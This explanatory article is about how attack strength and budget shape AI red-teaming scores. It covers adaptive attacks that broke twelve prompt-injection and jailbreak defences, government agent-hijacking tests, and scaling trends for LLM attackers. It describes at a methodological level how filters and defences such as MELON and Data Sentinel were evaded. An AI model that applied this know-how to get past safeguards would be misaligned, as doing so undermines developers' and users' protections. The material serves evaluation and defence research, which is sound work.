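# Matching the strength of adversarial tests to the robustness of the AI model under test

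## What attack strength is and how it changes a safety score

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking an AI model to find out how it fails. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a phishing campaign. Many developers also add safeguards around the model, such as a second model that screens its inputs and outputs. Red teamers try to get past both the training and the safeguards. They may be the developer's own staff, outside experts, government institutes or other AI models. Their results are often published as the percentage of cases in which the attack worked.

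That percentage depends on both how well the model resists attacks and how strong the attack is. A score near zero can come from a robust model or a weak attack, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

### How a test runs

A test usually starts from a fixed list of harmful requests. The attacker alters each request, for example by rewording it or wrapping it in a story, and sends the result to the *target*, which is the model alone or the model with its surrounding safeguards. A *judge*, which can be a person, a second language model or a simple search for refusal phrases, then decides, sometimes wrongly, whether the response gives the attacker what they wanted. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test cases that the judge counts as successes.

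The attack success rate (ASR) normally counts the goals an attacker achieves, not the individual attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if an attacker sends fifty versions of one request and the target complies only with the last, this is usually recorded as one success out of one. An ASR therefore means little without the *attack budget*, which is the attempts, computation, money or expert hours the attacker may use. In a published comparison they cite, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31% on the same model, but the new attack had 392 responses per request to choose from and the older one had a single response. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would reach 98% with 392 tries, so the comparison could not show which attack was better.

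Many of these tests look for *jailbreaks*, inputs by which a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it, or set it up, to refuse. A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests and not just for one. In a *prompt injection* the attacker is typically somebody other than the user, and hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model drops its user's task and does something else. (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call this *indirect* prompt injection and use the bare term for a wider class.)

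### What the attacker knows

Every test assumes some attacker, even if the testers don't describe one. A *threat model* is an explicit statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have.

With *white-box* access, the attacker can use the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Some services also return the probability of each possible next word, which gives the attacker a level of access between the two. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate setting. White-box access is a very strong assumption, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that testing with it shows how a target fares against the worst case.

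A *static attack* is a prompt or template that is written beforehand and stays the same whatever the target does. An *adaptive attack* changes based on the target's design or responses. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. When Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences adaptively, they got success rates above 90% for most of them, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

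A smaller experiment comes close to isolating the effect of attack strength on a single model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes prompt injection tests on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as an agent in a simulated office. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Red teamers then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, although the model had not changed.

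### Why strength has no single scale

*Attack strength* is an attack's ability to find failures in a given target. A tester can raise it by allowing more attempts, using more computation, hiring better attackers, giving them more access, telling them how the defence works, or letting the attack run over several conversation turns instead of one. These factors are distinct, though they often increase together.

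Repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may get a refusal now and an answer later. When CAISI repeated the same attacks 25 times each, average success on a set of five tasks rose from 57% to 80%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% even with the randomness setting at zero, and concludes that testing each prompt only once systematically underestimates the risk.

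An attack's size can be measured by computation as well as by number of attempts. GCG is a white-box attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a request. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that its default version needs 256,000 forward passes through the network for each request, after which it submits a single prompt. PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewording the request for another, needs up to 60,000 passes but generates up to 60 full responses from the target. PAIR is therefore the bigger attack by number of attempts, even though GCG uses more computation.

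Attacker skill is even harder to quantify. In research on image classifiers, algorithms that used little compute found weaknesses far more effectively than any human could. For language models, however, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, noted that human jailbreakers still outperformed the automated attacks of the time. Access and knowledge of the defence are also separate. Someone who has read the paper behind a filter knows how it works without having its weights, and someone with the weights of an open model may not know what filter a company has put in front of it. Beyer and colleagues observe that the common test sets consist mostly of short, single-turn exchanges in English, though there are signs that models become less robust over a longer conversation.

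Attack strength can't be reduced to a single number, because a model that withstands the stronger of two attacks may not withstand the weaker one. For example, R2D2, a model trained against GCG, holds up relatively well against other attacks that, like GCG, push the model towards a fixed opening phrase, but it remains susceptible to PAIR, which uses far less computation.

Even against the same model, the ranking of two attacks can reverse when their settings change. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that places the request inside nested fiction with one that repeatedly rewrites it, using the open model Vicuna-7B. Under the original settings, the rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points, but it could draw up to 25 responses per request while the fiction attack drew only one. When both attacks were given five responses, the rewriting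 attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the number of responses alone.

A model's robustness depends on the worst case, meaning the most damage that any permitted input could do. An attack, however strong, can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the damage it caused. Schwinn and colleagues describe this in terms of two bounds. Attacks give a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and mathematical proofs, where researchers can find them, give an upper bound. Such proofs exist for small image classifiers but are mostly out of reach for large language models, so testers of language models have the lower bound and little else. After a failed attack, nobody knows how much *residual vulnerability* the target has, meaning failures that remain after all the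 tests so far.

### Two invented models

A made-up example shows how the attempt budget changes a score. Suppose that 1 attempt in 100 succeeds against model A and 1 in 10,000 succeeds against model B. Suppose also that attempts are independent and that every request is equally hard. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then all K attempts in the budget fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Real requests differ a great deal in difficulty, which changes how this chance grows with K.

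| Attempts per request | ASR of model A | ASR of model B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.0% | 62.4 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 90.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 36.8 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Model B is a hundred times harder to break than Model A throughout. With one attempt per request, both models' failure rates are near zero. A test with 200 requests would find two failures in A on average and almost certainly none in B, but about 13% of the time it would find none in A either, and the two models would look identical. This is a *floor effect*. With 100,000 attempts per request, the attacker breaks practically every request on both models, so they again look identical. This is a *ceiling effect*. The gap is widest at about 460 attempts, where the attacker breaks 99% of requests on A and 4.5% on B.

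The best budget depends on the models being compared, so one that separated last year's models well can fail to separate this year's. For B and a model a hundred times harder to break than B, the best budget would be about 46,500 attempts. With only 460 attempts, attacks would rarely succeed against either model.

Real tests often reach the floor. On one set of red-team prompts, according to *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95. The paper still distinguished between these models by using item response theory, a statistical method known from school exams that accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The method gets more information from the few prompts that still work, but it cannot reveal failures that no prompt in the set provokes.

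*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) illustrates how unreliable measurement becomes when attacks rarely succeed. One guard model let through only 1% of the attacked prompts, and three estimates of how repeatable its pattern of failures was came out at −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704, so they measured nothing. The paper recommends first running a small test of the attack on the undefended target to check that it sometimes succeeds.

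The ceiling need not be at 100%. In one round of results in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), two targets with refusal rates of 68.7% and 96.3% tied after 100 draws per request: on each of them the attack had broken 22% of the requests. By then the attack had found nearly everything it was able to find, and the score no longer reflected how many draws each success had taken. At 10 draws the targets separated. (The tie came from a round before the researchers corrected an encoding problem, and a later corrected set of results had no such tie, but the arithmetic behind it holds: 100 draws will find a weakness with a 3% success rate about 95% of the time.)

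*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) turns the same point into a rule about evidence. A failed attack is stronger evidence that a model is safe when the attack succeeds much more often against unsafe models than safe ones. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, the factor is only 1.5, and if the two rates are equal, the odds don't change. An ASR doesn't show the difference between these rates, because it measures only how often the attack succeeded.

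A ceiling result can still be useful. If the threat model includes an attacker who can make 100,000 attempts, a test that breaks both models A and B correctly shows that both are unsafe against that attacker, though it doesn't show which is more robust.

### What a zero result proves

Suppose a tester makes 200 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 200 fail is (1 − p)^200, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 1.5%. The test therefore rules out success rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

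The 1.5% limit is the rate at which another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Model A's rate of 1% is below that limit. To lower the limit to model B's rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Public test sets are much smaller than that. Kaur calculates that no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of the widely used AdvBench set are still consistent with a rate as high as 0.57%, and that a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no harmful outputs on such a test 59% of the time.

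The rule also assumes that attempts are independent, which they usually aren't in a serious attack. By Kaur's reckoning, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run only one trial. By the same arithmetic, one failed campaign rules out only success rates above 95%. Fixed test sets have a milder version of the problem, because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each template, 200 prompts carry about as much information as 59 independent ones, which raises the limit from 1.5% to about 5%.

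The limit applies only to the attack the tester used, because a success rate depends on the target, the attack, the judge and the threat model. For example, 200 failed attempts with a static template put an upper limit on that template's success rate alone. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running the old attacks on more tasks would only have measured the 11% success rate more precisely.

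## Twelve defences tested again with attacks built against them

Most published defences for language models come with a low attack success rate, and the obvious way to check that figure is to design new attacks against the defence. Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, did this for twelve defences in October 2025. Ten of their tests concerned prompt injection and two concerned jailbreaks. They used only existing techniques, claiming that these would be enough once adapted to each defence and given a large budget.

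### One loop and four kinds of attacker

Every attack in these tests repeats four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them by how close the target came to the unwanted behaviour, selects the promising ones, and updates the method for producing the next batch. A static attack performs only the first step. The four versions of this loop need different amounts of information about the target.

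The gradient version, GCG, needs white-box access because it uses the target's gradients to decide which parts of its appended string to swap. Gradients work well on images, where a pixel can change by any small amount. Text can't change that gradually, so the attack has to round each suggested change to an actual piece of text, which makes it brittle. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and used theirs on only one defence.

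In the reinforcement learning version, a language model writes an attack, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The team ran 32 such sessions for each test case, and a training algorithm adjusted the attacking model's weights to favour attacks that scored well. This requires no gradients from the target, but the scores used the probability that the target assigned to particular words, so these experiments fall somewhere between black-box and white-box access. The team also gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence.

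The search version keeps a pool of candidate attacks and has a language model (here Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) rewrite them using earlier results, for up to 800 queries per scenario. It needs only the target's text and actions, so it can work with black-box access. While every attempt is failing, a success-or-failure signal can't show which attempts came closer, so a second language model scored each one from 1 to 10. When the defence was a filter, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually couldn't rely on having.

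In the last version, people write the attacks. More than 500 entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, where they typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it read them. The organisers did not tell the contestants whether a defence was in place.

Nasr and colleagues count a defence as not robust if any version of the loop breaks it, so for each defence they picked the attack they expected to work best. They also followed the original papers' test procedures, which differ. This is a sensible way to find out whether a defence fails, but the figures can't be used to rank the defences, and they warn against doing so.

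### What happened to the defences

Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the source of each piece of text so that the model can tell data from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The team tested both on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks and some of the data it reads contains an injection. AgentDojo's own static attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while the search attack succeeded in more than 95% for both defences. The third defence, RPO, adds a prompt optimised to stop jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement learning attack got past RPO 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

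Another three defences train the model itself on examples of attacks. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in 100% of cases against both Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, although with StruQ the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase.

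Filters are separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key to repeat and treats the data as hostile if the model fails to repeat it. The trained attacker found inputs that left the key intact but still switched the model to a different task, which it then performed about as well as an undefended model would. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, the calls probably came from the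 data and not from the user. The study comes closest to isolating the effect of knowing a defence in its tests of MELON. A search given no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B, because some of its injections happened to act only in the first run. Once the attacker had the MELON paper and its implementation, it soon found injections designed to do this, and the success rate rose to 95%.

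These before-and-after figures compare one fixed template, tried once, with the best of up to 800 tailored attempts, so they mix the effect of adaptation with the effect of making more attempts. A better way to judge a defence is to compare the same attack on the same model with and without the defence, which the paper's appendix makes possible. The table gives attack success rates on 80 AgentDojo scenarios for two of the four models the team tested. For Protect AI, it leaves out some attacker goals that the filter accidentally made impossible.

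| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

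On Gemini, Spotlighting barely lowers the success rate of even the static attack, from 30% to 28%. The 1% figure comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model on which the attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. A near-zero result credited to a defence can therefore be due largely to the underlying model.

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. This is a pure floor effect, and it means the attack could not have distinguished a useful defence from a useless one. The search attack could, and its results are less gloomy than the paper's summary. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance variation across 80 scenarios would normally produce. But the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a good deal from run to run, so this is not firm evidence that Spotlighting works.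 Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

MetaSecAlign's developers made it by training a Llama model. The training cut the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%, but cut that of search attacks only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries before the first successful search attack rose from 14 to 37, so the training seems mainly to have delayed these attacks.

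PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but with it in place, the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed fell from 74% to 39%. Attack success rates do not measure this loss, and a filter that blocks a lot of legitimate work will also block some attacks.

### People against the search attack

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded on 69% of these within 800 queries, while the contestants collectively succeeded on all 29.

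That comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of up to several hundred contestants broke it, whereas the search had a single run. The gap between the search and individual contestants is much smaller. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios; the best broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Still, the contest showed that the 31% of scenarios on which the search failed were all breakable. Anyone who ran only the automated test would have counted those as successes for the defence.

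When the contest's success rate is counted by submission instead of by scenario, it doesn't measure robustness, because it depends heavily on who took part and how often they submitted. Nasr and colleagues note that many submissions may come from beginners or from people repeating the same attack. By this count, attacks on MELON succeeded at most 2.4% of the time on any of the models, which would suggest a strong defence. But turning on PromptGuard raised the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.3% to 23.8%, which would imply that the filter helped attackers.

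### Why the original tests missed this

Many developers had tested their defences with attack strings collected from earlier work. Those strings were collected because they had worked against an older model, which is weak evidence that they would work against a new model behind a new defence.

Other defences had been tested with an optimising attack, but a generic one, usually something like GCG, taken unchanged from the paper that introduced it and run with little compute. Such an attack may change its input thousands of times in response to a target, but it is not adaptive in the sense used here unless someone has changed its objective to account for the defence. Data Sentinel's developers went further than most by using both GCG and some hand-made adaptive attacks, and still reported that their detector missed almost nothing.

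The third cause is overlap between training and testing. The developers of several defences trained them on known attacks, then tested them on attacks of the same sort. An attacker will look for attacks unlike those used in training, so doing well only on familiar ones is worth less here than in most of machine learning.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that defences based on prompts, filters, secret keys and training all fail for the same reason: they judge whether the incoming data looks or behaves like an injection. The attacker writes that data and can reword it until it passes. The user's request is the only thing the attacker can't change, so the paper proposes checking whether each action follows from that request.

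Their own re-test of seven defences on the small open model Qwen3-4B found less severe failures. The average success rate of the strongest attack in each case rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of this rise may come from selection, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. Their proposed defence kept the success rates of all six adaptive attacks below 10%, but they chose and ran those attacks themselves, and the field's history is a reason to wait for independent tests.

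### The same mistakes with image classifiers

Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but which a classifier gets wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on what the paper calls *obfuscated gradients*. These defences made the gradients useless to an attacker, for instance by adding randomness, but the misclassified images still existed. By approximating the missing gradients, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

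One of the seven defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers' strongest attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. They had considered an attack that accounted for many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of those choices, which reduced accuracy to zero.

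Thermometer encoding, combined with training on attacked images, had a claimed accuracy of 80% under attack. A stronger attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that training on attacked images achieves without the encoding. The developers had trained the model against an attack that their own encoding weakened, so it was never trained on a strong one.

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. A common fault in the earlier tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten a previous defence without asking what needed to change for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive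 attacks, because each defence needs its own.

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated much of the job anyway. Their AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and all but two had lower accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points.

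The two results are compatible. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. A standard attack exposes careless evaluations with little effort, and a defence that survives it should then be tested with an attack built against it.

Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack yet, and one check that image researchers use to catch broken attacks doesn't carry over either. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a different image, so any classifier should fail, and if it doesn't, the attack is broken. Schwinn and colleagues point out that attacks on language models already have no such limit, yet in early 2025 automated attacks still often failed, so an attack's failure no longer shows that it is broken.

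### The case for an attacker with unrestricted computation

Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power makes no sense. They wrote that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues agree. They test whether a defence works and leave it to others to measure how much computing power it takes to break.

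The argument comes from cryptography, where the convention since the nineteenth century has been to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. Ciphers do depend on the attacker's lack of computing power, so an objector might ask why a language model's defence shouldn't as well. The answer is about scale. Breaking a good cipher takes more computation than anyone can muster, whereas a defence that gives way to a cluster of rented processors in a day has only made the attacker wait. (The usual reply is that many real attackers do have small budgets, and that a defence which prices them out is worth having.)

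The dispute over assuming unlimited computation made little difference in this study, because an attacker with modest computing resources would also have broken most of these defences. Across the AgentDojo experiments, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding Spotlighting raised the median from 13 queries to 14. The assumption matters more for the cases where the attacks failed, since 800 queries is far from unlimited.

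### The US government's hijacking test

Nine months before the twelve-defence study, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) made the same point about a model with no added defence. Attacks written for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate to 81%. The model had resisted the known AgentDojo attacks much better than its predecessor, and a developer who tested only with those could fairly have reported progress.

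CAISI's red teamers, working with the UK AI Security Institute, got to 81% with attacks scored only on user tasks they had held back. This answers a possible objection to the search attack of Nasr and colleagues, which could tailor a separate injection to each scenario, with many tries at each, whereas a real attacker often plants one piece of text without knowing what the user will ask. CAISI's attacks, developed in a simulated workplace, also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings (travel, banking and the messaging service Slack).

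The 57% success rate that CAISI measured before repeating its attacks is an average over five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files for ransom. Success rates differed widely among the five, as would the damage. The average doesn't show that attacks often succeeded in running a malicious program, which could do serious harm.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later and much larger exercise, hosted by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and broke each model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. This gives testers a reason to develop attacks against the most robust model available, because they may learn very little about a robust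 model from attacks built on a weak one.

### Cheaper attacks, and defences still standing

A test that needs a team of specialists and a prize fund is hard to repeat for every new model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises the attacks in the twelve-defence study because they often involved a human and others can't reproduce them. The criticism about human involvement applies more to the contest than to the search attack, which ran without human guidance. The criticism about reproducibility is fair, because most teams keep strong attack tools private for fear of misuse.

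AutoDojo, their public alternative, uses a language model to rewrite injections. The model is told only whether its last attempt worked, and isn't told which defence it faces. PIGuard, which had blocked every static attack on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, let through 28% of AutoDojo's attacks. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same filter, but with a different model, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that attacks described as "adaptive" vary widely in strength.

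One defence in that experiment, Progent, held. It restricts which actions an agent may take, so it doesn't need to recognise injections. Nasr and colleagues had left out a related group of defences, including CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted data. Their attacks would have been bound to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios, though the designs suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing Progent and CaMeL as the earlier defences were tested, with an attacker who knows exactly which actions the rules allow. Near-zero attack success rates would then be much stronger evidence of robustness than they are now.

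Models themselves have also become harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that static injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks saved from Gray Swan's contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. People had invented these attacks to fit particular models, but the saved attacks had in effect become another static set.

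The Google DeepMind team therefore built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 agents that share notes and can make a total of 320 attempts per scenario. They tested it on 100 new scenarios with Gemini's external protections switched off. The attacker's goals were unrelated to the user's task but not necessarily harmful, so the results don't give a rate of real harm. The most robust target, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66% over all 320. Argon was also the attacker in those runs. When Kurakin and colleagues used older Gemini models as attackers, also with 150 attempts, the attacks on Argon succeeded in at most about 1% of scenarios.

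## Six hundred pairs of attacking and target models

Gemini 4 Argon was far better at attacking itself than older Gemini models were at attacking it, but that comparison covers one target and a few attackers from a single company. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect across more than 600 pairs of models. They fitted a formula that uses two models' scores on a general knowledge test to predict how often one will jailbreak the other.

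The first version of the study, released in May 2025, covered more than 500 pairs and called its result a scaling law. The revised version covers more pairs and uses the more modest term "scaling curve", which fits better because the curve has notable exceptions.

### The design

In each pair, one model wrote the jailbreaks and the other received them. There were 29 targets, each facing about 20 attackers on average. The researchers used four attack methods, in which a language model writes prompts in ordinary language, much as a human red teamer would. One is PAIR, the rewording attack. These methods need only black-box access to the target.

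Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 requests in HarmBench, so running one method on 600 pairs can take 750,000 attempts. Covering so many pairs limits the number of requests for each, which makes the score for any one pair rough. If an attacker's true success rate is 30%, a test on 50 requests will often give a score anywhere between 17% and 43%. The trend across pairs is therefore much stronger evidence than any single pair's score.

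Most chat models refuse to write jailbreaks. A very capable model that refused would look like a very weak attacker, so the researchers first removed the attackers' refusals but left the targets' in place. A commercial model with its refusals intact may therefore attack far less well than its test scores suggest.

More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success also correlated with high scores on the social science parts of the knowledge test. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion matters, and they urge developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. This evidence is only suggestive, because models that do well in psychology usually do well in physics too, which makes it hard to separate persuasiveness from general ability.

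### The capability gap

The study measures capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and physics. Most questions have ten options, so random guessing gets roughly 10% of them right.

A percentage point means more near the top of the scale, so subtracting one score from the other would be a poor way to compare two models. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors, while going from 60% to 65% removes only an eighth of them. The *logit* corrects for this by converting a proportion p into odds, p / (1 − p), and taking the natural logarithm. Scores of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90 have logits of 0, 1.39 and 2.20, respectively. On this scale, the step from 0.90 to 0.95 is three and a half times as large as the step from 0.60 to 0.65.

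The *capability gap* is the difference between the two logits:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

It is positive when the attacker is the more capable model, zero when the two are equal, and negative when the target is ahead. Panfilov and colleagues then fit a straight line for each target:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The slope k measures how quickly success rises as the attacker improves. The intercept b sets the success rate when attacker and target have the same score. Across the targets, the median k is 1.73 and the median b is −0.79.

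The same formula is perhaps easier to picture in odds. The odds that the attack succeeds are 0.45 times r to the power 1.73, where r is the attacker's odds of answering a question correctly divided by the target's. If the attacker's odds double while the target's stay the same, the odds of a successful attack more than triple.

### A worked example

For example, an attacker that scores 0.62 on MMLU-Pro has a logit of 0.49. If the target has the same score, the gap between their logits is zero, so logit(ASR) is −0.79, which is a success rate of about 31%.

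Against a target that scores 0.80, the gap is 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.34, which corresponds to a success rate of about 9%. Against a target that scores 0.90, the same steps give 2%.

| Attacker's score | Target at 0.62 | Target at 0.80 | Target at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 31% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 31% | 10% |
| 0.86 | 82% | 49% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 65% | 31% |

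A tester will more often want to use the formula in reverse, to find how capable the attacker must be for a given target. Aiming for a success rate of 50% keeps the result well away from both 0% and 100%. That rate has a logit of zero, so k × gap must equal 0.79, and the gap must be 0.79 / 1.73 = 0.46. For the target that scores 0.80, the attacker's logit has to be 1.39 + 0.46 = 1.84, a score of about 0.86. For the target that scores 0.90, the attacker would have to score about 0.93.

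### Choosing an attacker

Testers can use the formula to spot uninformative tests before spending anything on them. Suppose a developer uses a cheap open model that scores 0.62 to attack a model that scores 0.90, and sends 50 requests. At the predicted success rate of 2%, about one request would succeed, and about a third of such tests would produce no successes. Getting none is close to what the formula predicts for an ordinary target of that capability, so it is no reason to think that the safeguards are good.

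The formula also allows a rough adjustment for capability when comparing results. For the same attacker against a target at 0.80, it predicts a 9% success rate, or four or five successes in 50 requests. If the attacker had none, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time at that rate, the target is probably harder to break than its capability suggests. The conclusion is uncertain because the prediction uses the median slope and the median intercept. Real targets have their own slopes and intercepts, and there may be no target with both medians.

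For the same reason, an attacker at 0.86 won't necessarily succeed half the time on a particular target at 0.80. The formula gives a starting point, and a small pilot run against the actual target should settle the choice of attacker. A success rate near the middle of the scale suits a tester who wants to rank models, but one who wants to measure the worst case should use the strongest attacker the threat model allows.

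The numbers are also specific to the study's conditions: up to 25 attempts per request, these four methods, attackers without refusals, and requests like those in HarmBench. For example, the formula has no term for a filter in front of the target, so anyone who adds a filter would have to fit the line again.

The most capable models pose a more awkward problem because, by definition, nobody has a more capable attacker to test them with, except perhaps a developer with an unreleased model. The best public attacker is then the target itself or one of its rivals, so the capability gap is near zero and the predicted success rate is about 31%. This agrees in direction with Kurakin and colleagues' finding for Argon, though they tested prompt injection and the formula describes jailbreaks.

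MMLU-Pro also measures differences between models least reliably near the top of its range, where the logit magnifies them. According to the formula, raising an attacker's score from 0.90 to 0.92 increases its odds of success by about half, but a two-point difference can come from how the tester worded the questions or from errors in the answer key.

### Early Llama models and better methods

The clearest exceptions to the curve are early models in Meta's Llama family. They were not very capable, yet they resisted attackers that should have broken them easily, probably because of their safety training. Llama 2 in particular was notorious for refusing harmless requests because they contained an alarming word, and a model that refuses so readily will also refuse many jailbreaks. A low MMLU-Pro score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to jailbreak.

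The success rate depends on the attack method as well as the attacking model. A stronger method has a higher success rate at the same gap, which mainly raises b in the formula, though k could change too.

If a better method raised the success rate against an equal target from 31% to 50%, b would go from −0.79 to 0. With k unchanged, the attacker that scores 0.62 would then succeed 17% of the time against the target that scores 0.80, up from 9%. With the old method, the tester would need an attacker that scores 0.72 to reach 17%.

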